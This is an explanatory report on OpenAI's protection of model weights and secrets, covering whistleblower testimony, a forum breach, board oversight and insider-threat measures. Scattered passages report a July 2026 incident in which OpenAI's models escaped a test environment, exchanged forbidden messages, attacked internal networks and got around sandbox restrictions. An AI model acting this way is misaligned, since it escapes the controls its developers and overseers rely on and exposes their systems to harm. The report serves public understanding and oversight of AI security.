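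Neither the June 2024 rule nor the May 2026 entry clearly applies to models that OpenAI has already released. The 2024 rule's example is storage in the research environment, and the 2026 entry is about unreleased weights. OpenAI may well also require two approvals for the weights on the servers behind ChatGPT, but it has not specifically said so.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised tighter control over model weights but gave less detail about who approves access. Early that month, after finding that it could not rule out the Critical capability level for Astra, it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. On 26 August it wrote that it was "further controlling access to model weights" and referred readers to the technical report for detail. The report's plan lists four changes under a heading on "network and access protections", but they concern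 network traffic and set no rules about who may read weights or who must approve access.

The Preparedness Framework's wording may change. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The need for a firmer rule has grown since then, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September. Anyone who stole a copy of such a model could use it to break into well-protected systems.

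### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Several facts that would show how well the approval rule works remain private:

- How many people must approve access to weights. "Multi-party" could mean two approvers, or one approver in addition to the person asking.
- Who the approvers are, and whether any of them work outside the requester's own team.
- How many people can read the weights of an unreleased model at a given time, including administrators and people who control running jobs.
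- How long a grant lasts, and what someone must do to renew it.
- Whether the exceptions that OpenAI allows in its research environment can waive the approval rule for weights, for example when a training run fails at night and only one approver is awake.
- How often approvers refuse a request.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the approvers' names private, since a thief who had them would know whom to deceive or bribe. The number of approvers required is less sensitive, because an attacker who learned that the rule calls for, say, two people from different departments would mainly learn that the theft is difficult. A rough count of people with access would help attackers a little, by showing how widely they have to search, but it would help outsiders much more, since they could compare it from year to year.

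The refusal rate would be harder to interpret. If approvers refuse almost nothing, staff may be asking only for what they need, or the approvers may be granting requests without reading them. An auditor could tell which by sampling approved requests and checking whether each person had a task that required the weights.

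## What did former employees say about the same period?

OpenAI does not disclose how many people could copy its model weights. William Saunders, a former employee, told US senators in September 2024 that for long periods while he worked at the company, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Few former staff have spoken publicly about security at OpenAI, as opposed to the safety of its models. Two others who have are Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, and Jan Leike, who left a month later. All three worked on superalignment, a team that researched how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. They may have heard about the same problems from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who didn't know each other.

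### Saunders's testimony

Saunders testified on 17 September 2024 at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing, alongside a former OpenAI director and former Google and Meta employees. He had resigned that February after three years at the company, so his account covers roughly early 2021 to February 2024. The claim about GPT-4 covers a shorter period, because OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022.

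In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders wrote that "hundreds of other engineers" could have stolen the models. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), he said "employees" instead when he read the statement aloud. The written wording is probably more careful, but it still implies a very widespread weakness. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in June 2024 that OpenAI had at most a few hundred people working directly on better algorithms. The special privileges of a few administrators can't easily explain a number as large as Saunders's. The cause was more likely a flaw that anyone with an ordinary technical account could have used, such as a shared password or badly configured storage.

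Saunders said that engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the models. This suggests that nothing would have stopped the model files from leaving, but he did not mention limits on outgoing traffic or say whether anyone monitoring the systems would have noticed. He also did not describe or date the vulnerabilities, explain how he knew about them, or say that anyone had used them.

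He testified under oath, lying to Congress is a crime, and many former colleagues could have contradicted him. This is good evidence that he believed what he said. But he worked on alignment research, not security, and may not have known about every control that would have hindered a thief. He had also resigned in protest and was asking the senators for regulation, which gave him a reason to emphasize the worst periods.

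Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether AI companies reward their staff for working on safety. Saunders replied that OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed researchers down or gave them extra work. That would explain how a vulnerability could stay open long after someone had found it. OpenAI described the same tension more favourably in June 2024, when it wrote that exceptions to its security rules are sometimes vital for research.

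Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The company appears never to have answered his claim directly. It came closest in its February 2025 update, where it reported investing in safeguards against insiders and mentioned the description of its research supercomputers that it had published three months before Saunders testified. OpenAI did not deny in the update that the vulnerabilities had existed, or say when it had fixed them.

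### The breach of the discussion forum

In early July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The Times relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. The fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

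The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to the two sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so no weights were stolen. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, or how much a competitor could have learned from the discussions.

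Executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The sources said the executives did not disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also took the hacker to be a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security.

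Keeping the theft from the public was fairly ordinary. American laws on reporting breaches mostly concern personal data, and companies often say nothing when they lose trade secrets. The decision not to involve the FBI is harder to defend. A private individual can sell stolen information to a government, and investigators might have been able to check who the hacker was. The news also made some employees fear that China could steal the company's technology, and it led to questions about how seriously OpenAI took security.

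OpenAI did not dispute the breach. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and informed the board. Matt Knight, the head of security, said that OpenAI had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. The breach is therefore well established, but the account of how far the hacker got rests on the anonymous sources. They probably heard this from the executives who briefed the staff, in which case it is OpenAI's own assessment at second hand. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, but this conflict of interest does not seem to have distorted the story, which included the executives' reasons for staying silent.

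The public learned of the breach about 15 months after the staff did.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI in 2023, gave his account to Patel in an interview published on 4 June 2024, about two months after his dismissal. He recalled writing an internal memo in 2023 in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful.

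A few weeks later, he said, a major security incident occurred, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He gathered that the board then pressed management about security. Within days, managers let him know they were very unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

The memo is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses he had found. On the podcast he spoke mostly in general terms, saying that Google probably had the best security of any AI company, that the usual standard was like a start-up's, and that secrets would be easy to steal. He was more pointed about OpenAI's managers, who he said told him that security was their top priority but did not treat it as one when it required serious spending or trade-offs, even for basic measures. Saunders later told the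 senators something similar about research velocity.

Aschenbrenner was less worried than OpenAI about the theft of weights in the short term, and thought it mattered little at that point whether someone stole GPT-4's. He thought people underrated the importance of unpublished methods, since a rival without them might fall years behind. He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin immediately, because defences strong enough to resist Chinese espionage would take a long time to build and need much more than access controls.

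### Why did OpenAI dismiss him?

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The site relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document of his own ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said staff did this all the time and that he had first removed a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he pressed the company to identify the confidential part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically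 valuable work.

He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. When Patel pressed him, he explained that the company had cited the warning he received for sending the memo to the board. By his account, OpenAI treated the shared document as the offence, and the earlier warning over the memo made the penalty heavier. He said the company had also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in a way it disliked.

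OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was the leak. *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, published by Transformer, covered the interview in June 2024, but OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. A month later Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

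OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner agree that the company gave leaking as the main reason for firing him and that he had raised concerns about security. They disagree about whether his memo on those concerns contributed to the firing. OpenAI might say that his concerns did not lead to his firing if it saw the written warning he received as a response to how he had circulated the memo rather than to its contents. The warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting could settle the question, but neither is public.

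Nobody else has publicly confirmed what Aschenbrenner says he heard in those meetings. He admitted that he had not always been diplomatic, and some former colleagues have questioned how careful he was with secrets. Goldman (2025) reported in a Fortune profile that two people had overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied this through spokespeople, and the alleged conversation played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

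He also had a financial interest in the subject, because in June 2024 he started an investment fund based on the idea that AI would soon become extremely powerful. But he told Patel that he had turned down OpenAI equity worth nearly a million dollars because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it.

Aschenbrenner said he had shared the document as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, and that it was more than six months old when the company went through his files and found it. If so, an employee in 2023 could send an internal document to outsiders from a work account, and OpenAI either did not notice or did not object for half a year.

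### Was there a second incident?

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the forum breach and alluded to the breach on the podcast. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had addressed the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

His own remarks support her. He told Patel that OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. He was dismissed in April 2024, so he would have joined in the spring of 2023 at the earliest, probably after executives had told the staff about the breach. Yet he remembered an incident a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee.

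If both accounts are right, OpenAI had a second incident in 2023 that alarmed Aschenbrenner enough to approach the board, and it has not described that incident publicly. Patel's transcript does not identify it. A footnote says only that an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He may instead have misremembered the order of events, or learned something new about the forum breach and counted that as the incident.

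The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a Malaysian newspaper's shorter version of the Times story, omits Bourgeois's statement that the breach happened before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI.

### Leike, and the people who stayed silent

Leike had led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote on X that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models, including on security and confidentiality, but he gave no examples. Blumenthal read the post aloud at the September hearing. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, replied that OpenAI first had to get security right, so that nobody could steal a dangerous model before the company had worked out what the model could do.

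The lack of other named witnesses is weak evidence about how good OpenAI's security was. Saunders testified that OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after they became public, but former staff still had a duty to protect confidential information. Saunders attached an open letter to his testimony, in which he and other current and former employees of AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. However, Reuters later reported long-standing staff concerns that are consistent with Saunders's description of long periods of weakness.

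Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director at the hearing, served on the board until November 2023. According to the Times's sources, executives told the board about the forum breach while she was a member. At the hearing she gave examples of rushed product launches, but in July 2026 she told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI should share far more about how its models had escaped a test environment that month.

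In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity and how it prevented foreign adversaries from stealing a model. By then OpenAI had publicly thanked Aschenbrenner for raising such concerns, so the answer to the first question was yes. NDTV reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied with assurances about safety and said that staff had ways to raise concerns.

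### Do these accounts contradict the June 2024 post?

OpenAI published its description of the research environment one day after Patel published his interview with Aschenbrenner. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a technical post of that length takes more than a day to write and approve.

| Account | Period it covers | Date made public |
|---|---|---|
| Forum breach | Early 2023 | July 2024 |
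| Saunders | About early 2021 to February 2024 | September 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner | Spring 2023 at the earliest, to April 2024 | 4 June 2024 |
| Leike | Up to May 2024 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI's post | June 2024 | 5 June 2024 |

Saunders's testimony is best read as describing an earlier state of OpenAI's security, so it does not contradict the post. OpenAI was describing its controls as of June 2024, four months after he left. He used the past tense and spoke of "long periods", which suggests that the vulnerabilities had opened and closed while he was there.

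OpenAI did not say in the post when it introduced AccessManager or the rule that more than one person must approve access to weights. If it introduced them after February 2024, Saunders never worked under them. If they were already in force while he was there, his testimony is far more damaging, because he said that engineers could bypass the access controls. Engineers might then have been able to get around the same rules that OpenAI later presented as protection for its weights.

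Saunders's testimony is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI promised in 2023. The company made its White House commitment on insider threats that July and restated it in October. He worked there for about seven months after the July commitment. If one of the long periods he described fell within those months, hundreds of engineers could have taken OpenAI's best model while the commitment was in place. He gave no dates, so this is only a possibility. A company can also invest heavily in security and still have serious flaws.

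The forum breach and the document Aschenbrenner shared both involved ordinary office software, and OpenAI did not describe in the post how it protects that. It named algorithmic secrets among the things it was protecting, but the controls it described mainly cover the research clusters, their attached storage, and the accounts and pipelines that control both. Those controls cannot stop a hacker from reading conversations on a staff forum or an employee from sharing a Google Doc with someone outside the company.

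## What did the board's Safety and Security Committee ask for?

In September 2024, three months after describing its research environment, OpenAI promised to limit how widely information spreads inside the company. The promise came out of a review by the board's Safety and Security Committee and addressed the weakness behind the forum breach.

### Formation and membership

The board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards, and would then make recommendations to the full board.

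Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, led the committee. Its members included Altman and five senior employees, one of whom was Matt Knight, the head of security, who would help review his own department. Insiders know where the weaknesses are but have reasons to play them down. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role might attract scrutiny because Leike had just accused the company of neglecting its safety culture.

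OpenAI published the results on 16 September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) also announced that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman and Taylor left, and OpenAI named no employees among the members. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee's powers had grown from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

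| Date | Chair | Other directors on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman |
| Summer 2024 | Bret Taylor | Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman, Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter | D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| September 2026 | Zico Kolter | Paul Christiano, and probably D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |

Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, has the most obvious security background. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, named only Kolter as a fellow committee member when it announced Christiano's appointment, but Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman were still on the board.

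### The security recommendations

OpenAI said it was adopting recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, openness about its safety work, collaboration with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for its models. It published its own summary instead of the committee's text. In May it had said it would report only the recommendations it adopted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee asked for more or set any deadlines.

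The security commitments take up one sentence. OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", which means dividing up what staff can see. This helps protect algorithmic secrets because a hacker with one employee's account can read less. If 1,000 employees share one research forum, any one account gives access to all of it. Splitting the forum equally among ten teams would reduce that to about a tenth.

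OpenAI did not say whether the segmentation covers chats, documents or code. The word "expanded" implies that some segmentation already existed, and "pursuing" implies that the rest was still to come. OpenAI cited no outside check. Information tenting, which restricts knowledge of a project to staff formally admitted to it, may be one result. However, the list of measures against insiders in OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework includes screening, training and monitoring of staff, but not segmentation.

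Segmenting information can also slow down warnings. In late May, before the July 2026 incident, one OpenAI team saw models exchanging forbidden messages, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI has not blamed segmentation for this. Still, a company that restricts information more tightly needs a reliable way to get warnings to the right people.

OpenAI also promised more staff for the teams that watch for attacks around the clock. An auditor could check this by counting the people on each shift, but OpenAI gave no numbers and did not say whether the teams watch its research clusters in addition to ChatGPT. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it claimed "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", evidently a misprint for 24/7/365. That indicates someone is available to respond, but not how many people are watching or whether OpenAI hired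 more.

The July incident provides some indirect evidence of weekend staffing, since OpenAI opened a security incident on Sunday 5 July and began stopping the offending test runs on Sunday 19 July. But by OpenAI's account, the models had been attacking its internal networks since 13 July. The weak point seems to have been noticing the attack, which more staff would fix only if they had the right alerts.

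The remaining commitment was to "continued investment in ongoing initiatives" to secure research and product infrastructure. It is broad, specifies no controls, and describes work OpenAI was already doing, so almost any spending would satisfy it. The simulated attacks by SpecterOps in 2025 and the stronger sandboxes of August 2026 both fit the description, but OpenAI attributed the sandboxes to the July incident and Astra's capabilities, not to the committee's review.

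OpenAI added that it was "carefully evaluating" an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, through which companies would warn each other about attacks. Banks have had one for decades. OpenAI committed only to considering the idea, and the Frontier Governance Framework does not mention such a centre.

### Outside testing and the committee's approval

There is better evidence that OpenAI followed through on collaboration with outsiders. In 2024 OpenAI promised to look for more opportunities for independent testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes security work with American and British government bodies. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This goes well beyond the 2024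 promise, although OpenAI did not list protection of the weights among the subjects.

In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve the single safety framework, but its later frameworks describe a weaker role. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, company leaders decide on safeguards and the committee "provides oversight" of those decisions. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department manages updates and presents material ones to the committee "for oversight". Approval would let the committee stop a document, but with oversight alone it may only learn of a decision afterwards. The committee may still approve frameworks in practice, because it gained a broader approval right in October 2025.

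### What Delaware and California required

That month OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest description of the committee's position:

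- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
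- The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced similar terms. Both states also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the clause does not mention needing the state's permission.

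Read broadly, the approval right covers the protection of model weights, so the committee could, for example, refuse to let a training run start until OpenAI had fixed a storage flaw. But the only drastic step the agreement mentions is halting a release, which would not protect an unreleased model's weights from theft. That step also would not have applied to the main model behind the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The contract and the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority would show the extent of that authority. In September 2026, critics asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract.

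### The committee's part in the July 2026 review

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident and said the committee was overseeing the review. The company had also imposed strict temporary controls on its infrastructure, which slowed research, and said it was regularly briefing the committee on "these controls and their impact". A week later, it said it would take the completed review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.

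OpenAI's spokesperson also cited the committee's oversight to Fortune in July, as other AI executives were demanding more information. OpenAI's 26 August post on the findings promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting one, but did not mention the committee. The public therefore knows that OpenAI briefed the committee, but not what the committee asked for.

If OpenAI keeps its 2024 promise, the rewritten Preparedness Framework will also need the committee's approval.

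### Has the committee used its powers?

Some critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would stand up to the company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley welcomed the committee's power to halt releases, but noted that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors meant less because, apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards.

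The best evidence against the claim that the powers went unused is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony and accepts it as showing that OpenAI was complying with this part of the agreement.

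Kolter's examples concern releases, so they do not show whether the committee has ever used its authority over the security of research systems. Nobody has said publicly which models the committee delayed or why. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee asked for little.

The campaign's main complaint in 2026 was about the events of July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them. The committee could not have acted on warning signs it had not heard about, but if it did know, its failure to stop the tests would be much more troubling.

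The campaigners also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is accurate about who does the daily work, but it is in some tension with the agreements, which gave the nonprofit the job of checking that work. The campaigners counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer.

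Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, published in translation. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

Christiano's appointment that month met one of the campaign's demands. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he is the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Both states required a second such director within a year. (California's text specifies a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's does not.) He also adds technical knowledge, though he is another part-time member and not staff.

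Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee directly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about new model designs to the press and said they had followed the company's norms when working with outsiders. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. OpenAI began to do so the following month. Their account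 of the dismissals is one-sided, but the fear they describe would matter a great deal to the committee, which has no staff of its own and depends on executives and employees to tell it when something has gone wrong.

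## How does OpenAI guard against its own employees?

OpenAI has published little about insider threats. Its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers them in three sentences, stating that OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly, monitors internal activity for anything unusual, and runs its models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic. Other public information comes from a newspaper report in July 2025, a criminal case, and a dispute over three dismissals in October 2026.

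### Screening, training and monitoring

OpenAI did not explain what its screening involves. A check before hiring can turn up a criminal record or a false CV, but it can't reveal a bribe or threat that comes later. Repeated checks might, though OpenAI has not said whether it does them. Training mainly helps people who already want to follow the rules, for example by teaching them to recognise a fake login page.

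Monitoring is meant to catch someone who has already decided to steal. Usually, software learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when the pattern changes, such as when a researcher who opens ten documents a day suddenly copies thousands. The White House commitments of July 2023 included a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI comes closest to confirming that it has one in its sentence on monitoring. It did not say what the software watches or how many people read the alerts.

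The number of people being monitored matters because most alerts are false. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing secrets. Each month its software flags 1% of the honest employees and has a 90% chance of flagging the thief. Investigators then have a list of about 50 innocent people and, most likely, the thief, whom they have to identify without treating everyone on the list as a suspect. False alerts are probably more common at an AI company, where researchers often run unusual programs and move large files for good reasons.

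OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator in 2024, so it was at least trying to staff this work two years before the framework. It has not said how many investigators it employs.

The entry is about people, but the sandboxes it mentions limit both what an employee can do through a job that runs a model and what the model itself can do. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around restrictions of this kind.

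### What the Financial Times reported in July 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security against corporate spying. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted that the changes happened, but the details come from the anonymous sources.

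The most distinctive measure was information tenting. In the report's example, employees working on o1, a model OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. Approval rules for storage protect files, but algorithmic secrets get out most easily through conversation, which tenting restricts. As a result, a rival who hires an employee away learns only about the projects that person was part of.

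Tents have drawbacks. A researcher outside one can't warn the people inside that she already tried their idea and it failed. Safety staff can't object to a design they haven't heard about. The rule also depends heavily on employees following it, because software can't stop colleagues from discussing a project in person.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, four days before it announced the "expanded internal information segmentation" that its Safety and Security Committee had recommended. OpenAI had therefore already restricted which employees had access to information about o1, which fits the word "expanded".

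Several of the other measures were less new than the headlines suggested:

| Measure reported in July 2025 | What OpenAI had already published | Does it hinder distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | A promise of more segmentation, September 2024 | Barely |
| Fingerprint checks on office rooms | Nothing specific to offices | No |
| Offline systems | A goal, May 2024 | No |
| Deny-by-default connections | A working control, June 2024 | No |
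| Stricter vetting of staff | General promises of insider safeguards | Only if an employee is helping the rival |
| Tighter entry to data centres | Conventional protections, May 2024 | No |

Offline systems would be the biggest advance, because OpenAI had presented them in 2024 as something still to achieve. But The Decoder described internal systems as staying offline "unless they receive explicit approval for internet access". That could mean only that OpenAI blocked outbound connections by default, which it already claimed to do. The Financial Times's sources may have meant that some machines had no outside connection and others had a short list of approved connections. OpenAI was still publishing plans and tests for offline training in October 2026, so any fully offline systems in 2025 probably did not include all of its training clusters.

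The report also said that Dane Stuckey had joined as chief information security officer from Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments and armed forces. The Decoder counted Paul Nakasone as another security hire, but he is a board member who oversees the security staff and does not manage them.

### Does DeepSeek explain the changes?

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's security changes followed the accusation and that DeepSeek had not commented on it.

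The dates don't support DeepSeek as the origin of the measures. OpenAI described deny-by-default egress seven months before R1 appeared and put a tent around o1 at least four months before. R1 could still have persuaded executives to spend more and move faster, which would fit both the newspaper's account and OpenAI's denial that a specific incident was responsible.

The larger difficulty is technical, because a rival can collect a model's answers without entering an OpenAI building or bribing anyone. If it opens 1,000 customer accounts and each one asks 50 questions a day, it will have a million answers after 20 days. At about four kilobytes each, they fill four gigabytes, which is 1/250 the size of a one-terabyte file of weights. Fingerprint locks and offline storage don't prevent this, because OpenAI's own servers send out the answers as part of the service it sells.

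Insider controls would help against an employee who collects thousands of answers from an unreleased model and passes them to a competitor. Nobody has publicly accused DeepSeek of doing this.

The measures that hinder ordinary distillation are in the product, where OpenAI can cap how much each account can query its models, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and withhold the outputs most useful for training. With o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Distillation was still a concern more than a year after the reported clampdown, when OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September 2026.

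DeepSeek makes more sense as a reason to protect methods. If a Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI's best reasoning model within months, unpublished training techniques were a large part of whatever lead OpenAI still had, and tents protect those techniques. American officials were also warning companies about Chinese industrial espionage. This explanation doesn't require DeepSeek to have stolen anything from inside OpenAI.

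### The listening device

The one public criminal case against an OpenAI insider also concerns conversations. Prosecutors say the engineer arrested on 9 October 2026 hid a recording device in a USB port on the back of a conference room television. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), executives often used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Such a device gets around tenting because it can record people discussing projects the engineer was never admitted to.

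The Justice Department's detention memo alleges that he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Agents arrested him days before he was due to fly there on a one-way ticket at the start of his parental leave. His lawyers declined to comment, and the allegations remain unproven.

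If they are true, screening would have had little chance of exposing him unless the contact began before OpenAI hired him and a check found it. Most employers can't read WhatsApp messages on a private phone. Companies use stock vesting to keep staff from leaving, and here it may have kept a hostile insider in place for longer.

The case is also some of the best public evidence that OpenAI can catch an insider. The company said it had identified the engineer itself, referred him to the FBI and fired him. Prosecutors released images from a hidden camera that they say show him checking the device, so somebody had apparently found or suspected it and waited for its owner to come back. How long the device had been recording by then is also important.

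OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that point that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention conversations, which a microphone records.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Eight days before that arrest, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the newspaper's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

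Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property and denied ever sharing any, according to NPR's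 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

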